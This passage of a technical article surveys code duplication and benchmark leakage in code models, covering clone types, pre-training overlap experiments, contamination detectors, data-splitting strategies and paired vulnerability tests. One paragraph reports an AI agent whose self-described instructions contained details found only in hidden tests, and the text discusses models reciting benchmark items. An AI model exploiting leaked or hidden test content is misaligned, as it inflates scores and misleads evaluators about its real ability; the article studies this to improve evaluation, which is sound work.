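
Language models could therefore help to find Type-4 clones, but comparing every pair in the earlier example would take nine million queries. Zhu and colleagues recommend first using conventional detectors to reduce the number of comparisons, though any Type-4 clone that those detectors miss would never reach the language model.

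### Should a Type-4 clone count as a duplicate?

Suppose a model is tested on writing a function that sorts a list, and its training data included a different sorting function. The model can't copy the answer word for word, but it has trained on the same task. Whether this makes the test invalid depends on what the score is meant to measure.

The case for counting Type-4 clones as duplicates is that a model may recognize a task without being able to work it out. Lin and Chen compare such a model to a student who has memorized the solutions to worked examples. The student does as well as one who understands the method until both get an unfamiliar problem. Clone detectors' F1 falls on new functionalities, which shows that this happens with them too. Meeus and colleagues found that language models can reproduce the logic of training functions in different wording, which suggests that rewriting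 a function doesn't always stop a model from answering a test from memory.

The argument against excluding such code is that much of programming involves using known methods in new code, so a test without any familiar tasks would leave out work that coding tools are used for every day. Kitsios and colleagues cite a study in which Ishihara and colleagues searched 13,000 Java projects and found 56 functionalities copied often enough to be worth turning into libraries. But Kitsios and colleagues argue that most copied functionalities in large projects are new to any given detector, since the usual datasets cover only 10 to 104 functionalities.

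There is also no agreed limit on how different two pieces of code can be and still count as duplicates, as Svajlenko and Roy's open question about bubble sort and merge sort illustrates. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul accepted pairs of functions that computed different hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-1, because they considered the difference minor. GPT-4o rejected those pairs. If all hash functions count as duplicates of each other, a model trained on one of them can't be tested on any other.

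When deciding whether Type-4 clones count as duplicates, it helps to ask whether the correct answer for one implementation is also correct for another. For contest problems it largely is, because a solution in the training data reveals a method that works, so Type-4 clones should count as duplicates if the score is meant to measure problem solving. The same applies to clone detection, where Liu and colleagues' results show how much familiarity with a task can help a model.

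It is less clear whether to remove such clones when the task is naming or summarizing functions. Two functions that sort in different ways can both be called `sort`, so a clone in the training data can reveal the answer to a test example. But people will often use a naming tool on sorting functions, and it should recognize them. Removing the clones makes sense only if the test is meant to measure how well the tool handles unfamiliar functionality.

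In vulnerability detection, whether code is vulnerable usually depends on how it is written. All three versions of `copy_name` copy a name, but the loop and recursive versions have the same flaw, while the version with the added check is safe. A model that recognized only the task would give the same answer for all three. Type-4 clones are therefore mostly legitimate test items here, and removing them would discard useful variety. The exception is when the functionality itself is flawed. For example, a function that protects passwords with plain MD5 is weak however someone writes it, so a model that has learned to flag one such function could flag the others just by recognizing what they do.

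## What if the copies are in a language model's pre-training data?

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict tokens in a vast collection of code and text, much of it from public sites such as GitHub. Researchers can then fine-tune the model on a task dataset, but they test many recent models without this step. Test functions often come from GitHub too, so a model may have seen them in pre-training even if the task dataset's training and test sets share no duplicates.

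What a model can gain from a copy in its pre-training data depends on whether the copy includes the answer to the test. A copy of `copy_name` on GitHub has no label that marks it as vulnerable, so pre-training on it exposes a vulnerability detector to the function but not to the answer. In a test of writing code, the function itself is the answer, and in a test of describing code, the answer is often the comment above the function in the same file.

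### Paired models with and without the overlap

*On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* measures the overlap between five task datasets and CodeSearchNet, a collection of 6.4 million pieces of code used to pre-train CodeBERT, UniXcoder and CodeT5. The researchers ran Allamanis's tool with its usual thresholds and found near-duplicates in CodeSearchNet for 22.8% of CodeTrans (Java methods with C# translations), 15.0% of Python-150 (Python functions with descriptions) and 13.8% of TL-CodeSum (Java methods with descriptions). They found them for less than 5% of each of the other two datasets, Funcom and BigCloneBench.

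To test whether the overlap raises scores, the researchers pre-trained pairs of models from scratch. Both models in a pair had the same 100,000 pieces of code in their pre-training data. One model's data also included the 29,000 pieces that overlap with the task datasets, while the other's included 29,000 that don't. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on each task ten times, with different random seeds, and compared them only on test items from the overlap.

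The table gives the average scores of the model trained on the overlap and the one that wasn't. The translation and description scores are BLEU. In the search task, a model ranks 1,000 functions by how well they match a description. Its score for each description is 100 divided by the rank of the correct function, and the table gives the average.

| Task | All parameters tuned | LoRA | Prefix tuning |
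|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (CodeTrans) | 87.6 and 87.4 | 83.2 and 82.3 | 70.0 and 58.8 |
| Description (Python-150) | 19.2 and 19.1 | 17.8 and 17.0 | 17.2 and 16.0 |
| Description (TL-CodeSum) | 18.8 and 17.6 | 14.6 and 13.9 | 14.1 and 13.2 |
| Search (Python-150) | 79.0 and 78.3 | 77.8 and 76.6 | 75.1 and 73.9 |

When fine-tuning changed all the parameters, the advantage was small and statistically significant only for TL-CodeSum and search. With LoRA and prefix tuning, which train far fewer parameters, the advantage was significant on every task.

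The largest advantage, 11 points, was on translation from Java to C#. The pre-training data contained Java and Python but no C#, so the model had seen the Java methods without their translations. Prefix tuning also worked badly on this task, as even the better model scored far below the fully tuned ones.

The effect on a whole test set is smaller because most items have no copy in the pre-training data. For search with full fine-tuning, 14.8% of the test items overlap and the advantage is 0.7 points, which adds about 0.1 points to the total score. For translation with prefix tuning, the same calculation gives 2.5 points, but this is only a rough estimate because BLEU isn't a simple average over items.

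These figures may not carry over to current models. The overlap made up 22% of a very small pre-training set, and the models went through that set 20 times. Any one function makes up a much smaller share of a large model's training data, but a large model can also memorize more. The experiment also didn't cover decoder-only models, which include StarCoder and many other models that generate code.

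### Why lighter tuning preserves the leak

Full fine-tuning can change every weight in the model, so it may overwrite what the model memorized in pre-training, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Lighter fine-tuning methods change much less of the model.

LoRA and prefix tuning both leave the model's original parameters unchanged, so whatever was stored in them remains. LoRA learns a correction to add to each original matrix W, the product of two thin matrices. If W has 768 rows and 768 columns, it contains 589,824 numbers. With the thickness of 8 used in the experiment, the two thin matrices contain 12,288 numbers in total, about 2% as many. Prefix tuning learns a few artificial tokens, 20 in the experiment, and feeds them to every layer along with the real input.

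The scores mostly fit this explanation. On three of the four tasks, seeing the overlap gave a larger advantage with both lighter methods than with full fine-tuning. The exception was TL-CodeSum, where the advantage was 1.25 points with full fine-tuning, 0.75 with LoRA and 0.95 with prefix tuning. The researchers also divided each advantage by the variation between runs. By that measure, the lighter methods had the larger effect on all four tasks, but on TL-CodeSum this is only because the lighter methods' results varied less.

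The researchers also tested the explanation by freezing between one and 11 of the search models' 12 layers, which excludes those layers from fine-tuning. The advantage from having seen the overlap tended to grow as they froze more layers (rank correlation 0.75). In the model that had seen the overlap, each additional frozen layer lowered the score by 0.25 points on the overlapping items and by 0.41 on the others. In the other model, the drops were nearly equal, at 0.37 and 0.38 points.

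The published models UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT and CodeBERT show a similar pattern. As the researchers froze more layers, the gap between these models' higher scores on CodeSearchNet items and their scores on other items grew. This suggests that the models memorized some of the test, but the evidence is indirect because there are no versions of them pre-trained without the overlap.

Models can retain some memorized pre-training data even after full fine-tuning. Given a short Java method that reads one character, a fine-tuned model wrote a description that ended with advice on which subclasses should override the method. The advice matched the original comment, but there was no sign of it in the code.

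### Does deduplicating the corpus help?

Developers of code models often remove duplicates from the data before pre-training. Mishra and colleagues used exact hashing and MinHash, with a Jaccard threshold of 0.7, to deduplicate code in 116 languages and discussions of bugs on GitHub. They didn't deduplicate the ordinary text they added, because others had already processed it.

Deduplication can remove a very large share of the files if developers start from raw GitHub data. In the 2017 count described earlier, surplus copies and near-duplicates together made up 86 to 90% of the files.

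Removing duplicates can improve a model, but it doesn't always. According to *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models*, Kocetkov and colleagues got better results from models pre-trained on a deduplicated version of The Stack, a collection of more than six terabytes of openly licensed code. However, JsNice became less accurate without duplicates, and Lee and colleagues' smaller models did about equally well on unique texts with or without deduplication.

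Deduplication also doesn't keep test items out of the corpus. It leaves one copy from each cluster, and that copy may be the answer to a test question. Developers need a separate step that removes everything matching a test item, including the last copy. Comparing whole files isn't enough, because a test function can be in a long, otherwise unrelated file.

### Searching a corpus for benchmarks

A benchmark is a public test set that many researchers use to compare models. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) searched the pre-training data of StarCoder, the predecessor of StarCoder2, for items from 83 programming benchmarks. They chose StarCoder because its data is public. They compared each benchmark item with every file in the same language, about 1.7 trillion pairs, using MinHash on pairs of neighboring tokens and a threshold of 0.7. People then checked the roughly 6,700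 matches and confirmed 1,950 as duplicates.

| Benchmark | Task | Items | Items found in the corpus | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs | Repairing small programs | 40 | 40 | 100% |
| BigCloneBench | Detecting clones | 912 | 508 | 55.7% |
| BugsInPy | Repairing real Python bugs | 501 | 55 | 11.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Resolving reported issues | 500 | 53 | 10.6% |
| HumanEval | Writing Python functions | 164 | 3 | 1.8% |
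| APPS | Solving contest problems | 10,000 | 108 | 1.1% |
| Devign | Detecting vulnerabilities | 2,730 | 7 | 0.3% |
| D2A | Detecting vulnerabilities | 4,600 | 4 | 0.1% |

The average share was 4.8% for the Python benchmarks, 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. QuixBugs alone accounts for 2.8 points of the Python average, and BigCloneBench alone accounts for 2.1 points of the Java average. The study lists APPS at 10.8%, but 108 of 10,000 is 1.1%, so the Python average should be about 4.5%.

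The copies came from several sources. The corpus included a copy of the whole QuixBugs repository, and nearly all the BigCloneBench matches came from one other repository. Many programmers publish their solutions to problems from LeetCode, a practice website, and several benchmarks use the same problems. StarCoder's developers had already used MinHash to remove duplicates, but Zhou and colleagues still found 84 matches for the 40 QuixBugs programs, about two each.

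They conclude that leakage is generally minimal, but their search must have missed many copies of single functions, because Jaccard similarity is low whenever one text is much longer than the other. If a file with 1,000 distinct pairs of neighboring tokens contains a whole function with 50, their similarity is at most 50/1,000 = 0.05. The low figures for Devign and D2A therefore don't show that those functions were absent from StarCoder's pre-training data.

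Zhou and colleagues also compared StarCoder's scores on leaked and other APPS problems. The seven-billion-parameter version solved 4.4% of the leaked test problems and 0.9% of the others on the first attempt, a ratio of 4.9. The two groups contain different problems, and problems with many posted solutions may be easier. The leaked group is also small. The published percentages would fit 45 problems, of which the model solved six when given three attempts at each. Only about 1% of APPS leaked, so a 3.5-point advantage on those problems adds less than 0.04 points to the overall score.

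### Base models that recite the test

A model's output can show that it has seen a benchmark if it reproduces the benchmark's text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four base models, which have been pre-trained but not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. A base model normally continues with more questions in the same format. The researchers checked whether these were other questions from the test, which they had not shown the model.

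HumanEval consists of 164 short Python problems, each with a description and a reference solution. A problem counted as leaked only if the model reproduced both in full, apart from differences in capitalization and spacing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base did this for 96.3% of the problems, MiMo-V2.5-Base for 73.8%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base for 9.1% and Hy3-preview-Base for 6.7%. After answering problem 66, ERNIE wrote out problems 67 to 70 in order, including the misspelling "examble". The order suggests that ERNIE's training data included the test file, not just scattered solutions.

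The strict rule misses some leaks. HumanEval+ has the same programming problems as HumanEval, with more tests and rewritten reference solutions. By this rule, only 6.1% of it leaked from ERNIE.

The researchers then recalculated each model's score with every leaked item marked wrong and called the result the Anti-Hack score. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, taking it from first to last among the four models. DeepSeek's average fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. On HumanEval, ERNIE's score fell from 100% to 3.7% and MiMo's from 98.8% to 25.8%.

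The Anti-Hack score is a lower limit, because a model might have solved some leaked problems without having seen them. The problems MiMo didn't recite make up 26.2% of HumanEval and contribute 25.8 points to its score, so it solved about 98% of them, almost the same as its success rate on the problems it recited. Either it had also memorized most of the others, or it could have solved nearly all of HumanEval anyway.

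The figures for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, support the same caution. ERNIE solved about 92% of the problems it recited and 86% of the rest. If the two groups are equally hard and ERNIE hadn't seen the rest, the leak added about 5 points to its score, although its Anti-Hack score is 74 points below that score.

Models can also learn hidden tests in later stages of training. In one task, an AI agent had to write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When researchers asked the model Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, the list included four vocal ranges that appeared only in the hidden tests. An automatic judge found possible cases of this kind in 34 of 66 tasks for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and in six for its predecessor, Kimi-K3.

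### Comparing tasks instead of code

A model can also learn the answer to a test question from different code for the same task. *TRACER* (Di, Huang and Zhang, 2026) therefore compares task descriptions and sorts each pair into one of four grades. The table is based on the paper's examples.

| Grade | Test task | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally identical | Return the largest number in a list | Find the largest number in an array |
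| Nearly identical | Return the largest number in a list | Return the largest number and its position |
| Shared logic | Return the longest string, settling ties alphabetically | Print the longest string |
| Unrelated | Reverse a string | Find the shortest path in a graph |

These grades replace the clone types because a search of the training data for matching code can miss a Type-4 clone of the solution, such as the recursive `copy_name`.

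The method has four steps.

1. A language model rewrites all the descriptions in a standard format.
2. An embedding model compares them. Pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9 count as functionally identical, and those at or below 0.6 count as unrelated.
3. A language model grades the pairs in between.
4. A language model removes trivial tasks, such as adding up a list, because these appear in countless tutorials.

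The researchers hand-graded 540 pairs drawn from three benchmarks and three fine-tuning datasets. The method reached an average F1 of 0.91 across the four grades with GPT-5 as the language model, and 0.72 with the much smaller Qwen3-14B. The method depends mostly on the third step, since embeddings alone gave an F1 of 0.37. The second step mainly saves money, cutting the cost of using GPT-5 from about $1,636 to $129.

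Di and colleagues also merged the first three grades into one, to compare their method with others that give only a yes or no. Their method then had an F1 of 0.92. An older method that compares both text and program code had an F1 of 0.65 and found only 57% of the related pairs. About half of the pairs were related, so calling every pair related would have given an F1 of 0.66.

The merged score uses a broad definition of contamination. Of the 265 related pairs, 128 share only their logic, and a model is supposed to learn a method from one problem and use it on another. The border between the middle grades is also unclear. The two tasks about the longest string could just as well count as nearly identical, and 37% of GPT-5's errors were confusions between neighboring grades. Pairs in the first two grades are better evidence that a score is too high.

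### When the training data are hidden

Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of it in a model's behavior. One sign is low perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, and a low value can mean either that the model has memorized the text or that the text is simple.

*SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) looks for leaked items by comparing each one with ten rewritten versions of itself. A language model writes these versions by renaming functions and variables and changing the example tests, without changing what the code does. If the original has a lower perplexity under the model being tested than all ten rewritten versions, the method reports a leak. In one example, the original had a perplexity of 1.71 and the rewritten versions ranged from 2.03 to 2.76. When only the tested model's output is available,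 the method gives the model the start of each version and measures how closely its continuation matches the real one.

The researchers tested this by training two models further on half of a set of APPS problems, mixed with ordinary text. The table shows how often the method correctly identified whether a problem was in that half. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Passes through the data | Qwen2.5-7B, perplexity | Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity | Qwen2.5-7B, output only | Llama-3.1-8B, output only |
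|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 70% | 55% | 52% |
| 3 | 89% | 82% | 66% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 84% | 82% | 79% |

After one pass, the method was wrong about at least a quarter of the problems, and with output alone it was barely better than guessing. Comparing perplexity with a fixed threshold was right only about half the time even after five passes.

The test also leaves out an important kind of error, the false alarm. Before the extra training, Li and colleagues removed every problem whose original was already easier for the model than its rewritten versions. This removed problems that the model might have seen before, but also those that would cause false alarms. An original may be easier simply because its author chose more common names than the language model that rewrote it.

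Results on published models suggest that such false alarms are common. The method flagged 58% of the BigCodeBench benchmark as leaked to StarCoder2-3B and 92% as leaked to DeepSeek-Coder. Both models came out before BigCodeBench was released in June 2024. Their training data could include some of the code the benchmark draws on, but is very unlikely to include most of its tasks.

Changing what a task requires is a cruder test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a repeat of an experiment in which Lo and Lo altered the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Familiarity with the originals could explain these drops, but the altered tasks may also be harder.

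Another approach is membership inference, which trains a classifier to tell whether a model has seen an item. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a stand-in model on some benchmark items and held out others, so they knew which ones it had seen. They recorded how closely its answers matched the reference solutions, whether the answers passed the tests, and their perplexity. They trained a classifier on these measurements and embeddings of the code, then applied it to the suspect model.

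The classifier did well when both models had the same design and the researchers had fine-tuned the suspect on the benchmark. Its average MCC was between 0.63 and 0.81, depending on the model. When the designs differed, as they usually would in practice, the average was between 0.41 and 0.57.

Zhao and colleagues also ran a test on a real leak, using the 108 APPS problems that Zhou and colleagues had found in StarCoder's data and 108 other APPS problems. Single stand-in models found 65 to 69% of the leaked problems with a precision of 0.59 to 0.64, which implies that they also flagged 36 to 48% of the others. The study reports an MCC of 0.41 to 0.47, but these error rates give only about 0.2 to 0.3. Some of the other 108 problems may be undiscovered leaks, so the true precision could be higher.

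Even so, the classifier would be of little use for cleaning a benchmark. Only 108 of the 10,000 problems in APPS are known leaks. A classifier that flags 67% of those and 42% of the rest would flag about 72 known leaks and 4,150 other problems, so fewer than 2% of the flagged problems would be known leaks. Estimating the leaked share of a whole benchmark is more realistic, provided researchers first measure the false-alarm rate on similar problems written after the model's training ended.

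## When should copies be removed, and how should the data be split?

Copies in the test set are a problem only if the finished tool won't be used on such copies. Allamanis therefore advises researchers to work out first what code the tool will have to handle, which differs from task to task, and then to make the test set resemble it.

### What code will the tool meet?

Programmers usually reuse a function by pasting it in whole. A code completion tool predicts what they type, so it rarely has to predict copied code. Its test set therefore shouldn't contain copies of the training data.

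For recovering names in obfuscated code, by contrast, both the training and test data should include multiple versions of common libraries. Websites often deliver JavaScript with every variable name shortened to a letter or two, and JsNice tries to restore meaningful names. Its developers told Allamanis that the code people submit often includes parts of common libraries, in several versions, so recognizing them is part of the task. JsNice reached 55% accuracy with cross-set duplicates and 34% without them. People who submit a bundle of libraries can expect accuracy nearer the first figure, while those who submit new code can expect accuracy nearer the second. Both figures are inexact forecasts because the share of copies in the dataset may differ from the share in what people submit.

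Both cases apply in part to vulnerability detection, because programmers copy flawed code too. Bui and colleagues searched popular GitHub projects for copies of known vulnerabilities and sent 400 proposed fixes to 284 projects. By June 2025 the projects had accepted 75 of the fixes, and 15 of the discoveries had led to new entries in the public vulnerability database. One copy was in radare2, a tool for analyzing compiled programs. The original function was in another project and had a memory flaw reported in 2015. The copy had the same flaw, though its names and layout were different.

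Akhoundali, Rietveld and colleagues (2025), in *Eradicating the Unseen*, traced a single flawed pattern across GitHub, a few lines of JavaScript that serve files from a website and first appeared around 2010. An attacker can put `../` in the web address to leave the public folder and read private files. The researchers ran each suspect program in an isolated container and attacked it automatically, confirming the flaw in 1,756 projects.

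The code a scanner checks will include copies of known flaws. Finding them is useful, so a test without any would understate the scanner's value. But a clone detector with a list of known flaws can find many of these copies without training on vulnerabilities. People need a learned detector mainly for unrecorded flaws, and a test full of copies is a poor measure of how well it finds those.

The best solution is to report recall separately for vulnerable functions with and without a copy in the training set. Users can then weight the two figures by how common copies are in their own code. If a detector finds 90% of the copied flaws and 40% of the others, its recall is 42.5% where one flaw in 20 is a copy, and 65% where half are. Copies that exist only because of how the dataset was built, such as D2A's repeated entries, belong in neither group.

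### What each split lets through

How the data is split determines how many copies end up on both sides. The table uses each study's own definition of near-duplicates, so the percentages for different datasets aren't strictly comparable.

| Split | What stays together | Copies that still cross | Measured example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, by function | Nothing | All kinds | 57% of VulSpot's vulnerable test functions |
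| Random, by commit | Functions changed together, and each function with its repair | Other versions, and copies elsewhere | 16% of VulSpot's vulnerable test functions |
| By project | All code from one project | Copied libraries and unrecorded forks | 8.9% of Java-Large's test files, compared with 24.1% for a random split |
| By date | Code from the same period | Old code that reappears | About 12% of VulSpot's later vulnerable functions |
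| By clone cluster | Every copy the detector finds | Every copy the detector misses | 0% of VulSpot's test functions, by the same detector |

In VulSpot, Ouchebara and Dupont reduced leakage from 57% to 16% just by keeping all functions from the same commit (one recorded set of changes to a project) in the same split, because the nearest copy of a flawed function is usually its repaired version.

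Splitting by project removes more of the duplication between training and test sets in some datasets than in others. Allamanis found that most near-duplicates in C#-19 lay within projects, because an earlier cleaning had already removed those between projects. Splitting that dataset by project should therefore leave very few near-duplicates shared between the two sets. The 8.9% figure for Java-Large is probably too low, because detectors that compare names miss more copies between projects than within them.

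Keeping projects apart also changes what the test measures. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) reports on a model that ranks lines of code by how soon someone will remove them. The score, called concordance, is the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. It was 0.83 when the researchers split the lines by file, about 0.75 when they split them by commit, and 0.72 when they trained on earlier lines and tested on later ones. A split by project gave the lowest score, but it measures how well the model transfers to projects it has never seen. A company that trains a tool on its own code and uses it on the same project doesn't need that test.

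One large project can also dominate the result. The Linux kernel supplies about 12,000 of VulSpot's vulnerable functions, while the test set for the split by project has only 1,635. Linux must therefore be on the training side, so the score doesn't measure how well a detector would do on Linux after training on other projects.

### Splitting by date

A random split can put a repaired function in the training set and its older, flawed version in the test set. Ding and colleagues call this "time travel" because a detector in actual use can't learn from a repair that nobody has written yet. Splitting the data by date prevents this.

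Old code can still reappear after the cut-off date. Allamanis gives the example of a developer who pastes existing code into a new file. VulSpot's published counts can be used to estimate how often this happens. Ouchebara and Dupont split the dataset by the date each vulnerability became public, then excluded any function with a near-duplicate in an earlier part. The three parts contain 15,517 of the 15,932 vulnerable functions, so the rule excluded 415. If kept, these would have made up 12% of the vulnerable functions in the validation and test sets.

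Some of the 415 may have been fair test items, because a repaired function sometimes turns out to have a second flaw. A detector in use would have to detect that flaw in a function from its training data. Excluding near-duplicates of older code can remove these cases from the test set.

Splitting data by date can lower accuracy by more than the reduction in near-duplicates explains. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (Larson and Leach, 2026) studied classifiers that sort malicious programs into families that share a code base, using images that show each program's bytes as gray dots. On one dataset, about 18% of the test images had a near-duplicate in the training set after a random split, compared with 2.3% after a split by date. Accuracy was 45.4% after the random split and 20.6% after the split by date. Near-duplicates of 18% of the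 test images can account for at most 18 points of the 25-point drop, so newer malware must also have been harder to classify.

A single cut-off date can give an unrepresentative score. In *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, concordance ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 across five cut-offs, depending on which projects were removing code at the time. The paper recommends using several cut-offs and reporting the spread.

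For a pre-trained language model, the cut-off date also has to be later than the end of the model's own training data. *JavaVulBench* has a test set of 12,139 Java functions linked to vulnerabilities published from July 2023 onward. Claude Sonnet 4's training data runs to March 2025, so the model could have seen 59% of that test set.

No split is the hardest for every model, as the F1 scores from the same benchmark show.

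| Split | UniXcoder | CodeBERT | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.446 | 0.422 | 0.341 | 0.343 |
| By project | 0.298 | 0 | 0.062 | 0.256 |
| By date | 0.171 | 0 | 0.335 | 0.097 |
| By kind of flaw | 0.345 | 0.118 | not reported | 0.159 |

DeepSeek-Coder did almost as well on later vulnerabilities as on a random split but failed on new projects. UniXcoder did worst on later vulnerabilities. The test sets differ in size and content, so these gaps don't measure leakage alone.

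### Splitting by clone cluster

Researchers can also put each clone cluster entirely on one side of the train/test split. This is the most direct remedy, but it depends on how well the detector finds clones. The 0% for VulSpot means only that the same detector finds no training copy of any test function.

*JavaVulBench* includes a split made after removing near-duplicates with a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8, and reports that this split is currently equivalent to the random one. But the dataset contains 4,964 repaired functions alongside their flawed versions, and many of those pairs probably differ by only a line or two. Either the rule exempted such pairs or the detector missed nearly all the near-duplicates. Readers who saw only the label "deduplicated" would trust the split too much.

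Several rules can work together. For their C and C++ detector, Le and Huynh grouped functions by project and commit, either removed exact copies and closely matching flawed and repaired versions or kept them in the same set, and trained only on commits made before the test period. But they no longer have the list of which function went into which set, which would have taken almost no effort to publish, so nobody can check how well the rules worked.

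### Removing copies or reducing their weight

When a model is already trained or published, it is suitable to remove duplicates that also appear in the training set from the test set alone. This shrinks the test set, sometimes drastically, as with D2A.

Deduplicating the whole dataset before the split also removes duplicates from the training set. Researchers can keep one entry from each cluster or discard every entry that has a copy. In VulSpot, the first option would remove 9.1% of the functions and the second 16.5%. Keeping one entry is usually better, because the second option removes every example of code popular enough to have been copied.

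Both options can change the mix of classes. When Larson and Leach kept one image per cluster in the malware dataset MaleVis, the largest class grew from 12.9% to 29.4% of the test set. In another dataset, three families had so few distinct images that none remained in the test set. Researchers should therefore report results for each class as well as the overall score.

Allamanis suggests an alternative that keeps all the entries. Each entry from a cluster of size c gets a weight of 1/c, so that every cluster counts as much as one unrepeated function:

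score = (sum of f/c over all entries) / (number of clusters)

Here f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a function without copies is a cluster of one. If a model is right about three of the five near-duplicates in a cluster, the cluster contributes 3/5 to the sum with weighting. If researchers instead keep only one entry, the cluster contributes 1 or 0, depending on which entry they keep.

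The same weights can be applied to the training loss, so that the model trains on all the variants without giving them too much importance. In either case, c must count only the copies within the set being weighted. A test function with four copies in the training set but no other copy in the test set should keep its full weight in the test.

Weighting corrects for repetition within a set but not for duplicates across sets. If a test function has a copy in the training set, a model can answer from memory just as easily whatever the function's weight. Weighting therefore works only with a split that keeps each cluster of duplicates in a single set.

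### Do copies in the training set do harm?

As described earlier, training on duplicates made code2vec slightly worse and JsNice better. Allamanis concludes that training on duplicates almost always hurts performance and names JsNice as the exception, but the full results are more mixed. PHOG, which predicts the next token, was about as accurate on identifiers after training with duplicates (48.9%) as without them (49.1%), and it was more accurate on strings with them (25.6% against 24.5%). The small neural model was also marginally more accurate on identifiers with duplicates, but the difference was smaller than its variation between runs.

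These comparisons can't separate the effect of duplicates from that of a smaller training set. The malware study by Larson and Leach includes an experiment that separates them. Their first attempt used a training set the same size as the deduplicated one, drawn at random from all images outside the test set. It failed as a control because the sample could include copies of test images, which would raise accuracy, and had fewer distinct images than the deduplicated set, which would lower it.

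They then kept the test set fixed and removed every cluster with a member in the test set from the remaining images. They drew two kinds of training set, equal in size, from the images that were left. One had a single image per cluster, and the other had random images along with their duplicates. They compared the two at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the size of the deduplicated training set.

Duplicates gave no significant advantage at any training-set size. At full size, training sets without duplicates gave accuracy 4.7 percentage points higher on one dataset and 2.2 points higher on two others, with no clear difference on the last two. When the researchers trained on all the remaining images, with the same clusters but 1.2 to 2.3 times as many images, accuracy stayed within 1.3 points of the result with one image per cluster.

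Extra copies therefore added almost nothing, and using them in place of distinct images wasted part of the training set. The result also shows that the earlier drop of 4 to 11 points in accuracy after deduplication on these datasets came from test images with copies in the training set, not from the smaller training set.

The finding may not fully apply to source code. Two near-identical malware images usually belong to the same family, so the difference between them rarely matters, but in vulnerability detection a small difference between two functions can determine the label.

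### Flawed functions and their repairs

The same-label rule keeps both versions of a repaired function in the dataset. Both should then go on the same side of the split, so that a model can't repeat the label it learned for one when tested on the other.

The same rule applies to examples in a prompt. Lu and Lagaisse gave language models a few labeled functions before asking about a new one. If either version of a function served as an example, they removed both versions from the test. They also checked that no test function was identical to an example.

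Pairs should be scored separately, because a detector that flags every function will find every flaw. Lu and Lagaisse tested LineVul, trained on Devign, on 263 recent pairs from Linux and Chromium. It flagged at least one flawed function for every vulnerability but got no pairs right. The best trained detector got 5.3% of the pairs right, and the best language model got 5.8%.

Ding and colleagues distinguish four outcomes for a pair. A model can get both versions right, flag both, clear both, or flag only the repaired one. Cichoń and Dmitruk calculated the expected results for a model that ignores the code and flags each function with probability p.

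| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both right | p(1 − p) |
| Both flagged | p² |
| Both cleared | (1 − p)² |
| Reversed | p(1 − p) |

Such a model gets 25% of the pairs right if p is 0.5, but only 9% if p is 0.9. The share of correct pairs therefore still depends partly on how readily a model flags code, though much less than F1 does. Subtracting the share of reversed pairs from the share of correct ones removes this effect. A model that ignores the code is equally likely to get a pair right or reversed, so the difference, which the researchers call the net score, is zero for any p.

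The net score can change a ranking. On 1,000 pairs, Qwen3-8B got 20.7% right and reversed 11.2%, for a net score of 9.5 points. Claude Opus 4.8 got fewer right, 17.7%, but reversed only 1.9%, so its net score was 15.8. For 37 of the 68 models tested, the net score was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This was not visible in their F1 scores, which depended mostly on how often the models flagged both versions.

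Paired tests also have weaknesses. The repaired version was longer in 87.5% of the pairs, so a detector trained on such pairs could learn to treat length as a sign of safety. Researchers can check for this by scoring pairs of nearly equal length separately. Some flaws are also impossible to judge from the function alone, because they depend on the code that calls it.

A paired test also leaves out the unrelated safe functions that make up most real code, so it can't measure how many false alarms a user would face. Ding and colleagues propose a second measure, the share of vulnerable functions a detector misses when its threshold is set to flag at most 0.5% of safe functions. For StarCoder2, trained and tested on PrimeVul, that share was 90%.

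### A short procedure

The following steps cover most function-level datasets.

1. Describe the code that the tool will meet, and decide whether it will include copies of known code.
2. Run a clone detector, check a sample of its matches by hand, and report the items it compares, its minimum length and its threshold. Repeat the analysis with a stricter and a looser threshold. On MaleVis, the measured drop in accuracy grew from 3.7 to 7.3 points as Larson and Leach loosened theirs.
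3. Report d and the distribution of cluster sizes, both overall and within each label.
4. Keep clusters, commits and repaired pairs whole when splitting the data. Split by date if the tool will judge future code, and by project if it will judge unfamiliar projects. Publish the list of entries in each set.
5. Score the same trained model on the full test set, on the test functions with a copy in the training set, and on those without. Compare the last two class by class, because copied functions may belong to easier classes.
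6. Run the simple matching program described earlier as a nearest-neighbor baseline on the same test sets, so that each test function gets the label of the most similar training function.

The nearest-neighbor baseline relies only on stored examples and a measure of similarity, so copies affect it more than they affect a trained model. On the five malware datasets where deduplication clearly lowered accuracy, a nearest-neighbor program lost 17 to 34 points, while the neural network ResNet-50 lost 4 to 11. If the baseline comes close to the real model on the full test set but falls far behind after the copies are removed, the original test mostly measured memorization. If the baseline still does well without the copies, either the detector has missed many of them or similar functions tend to share a label for some other reason, such as coming from the same project.

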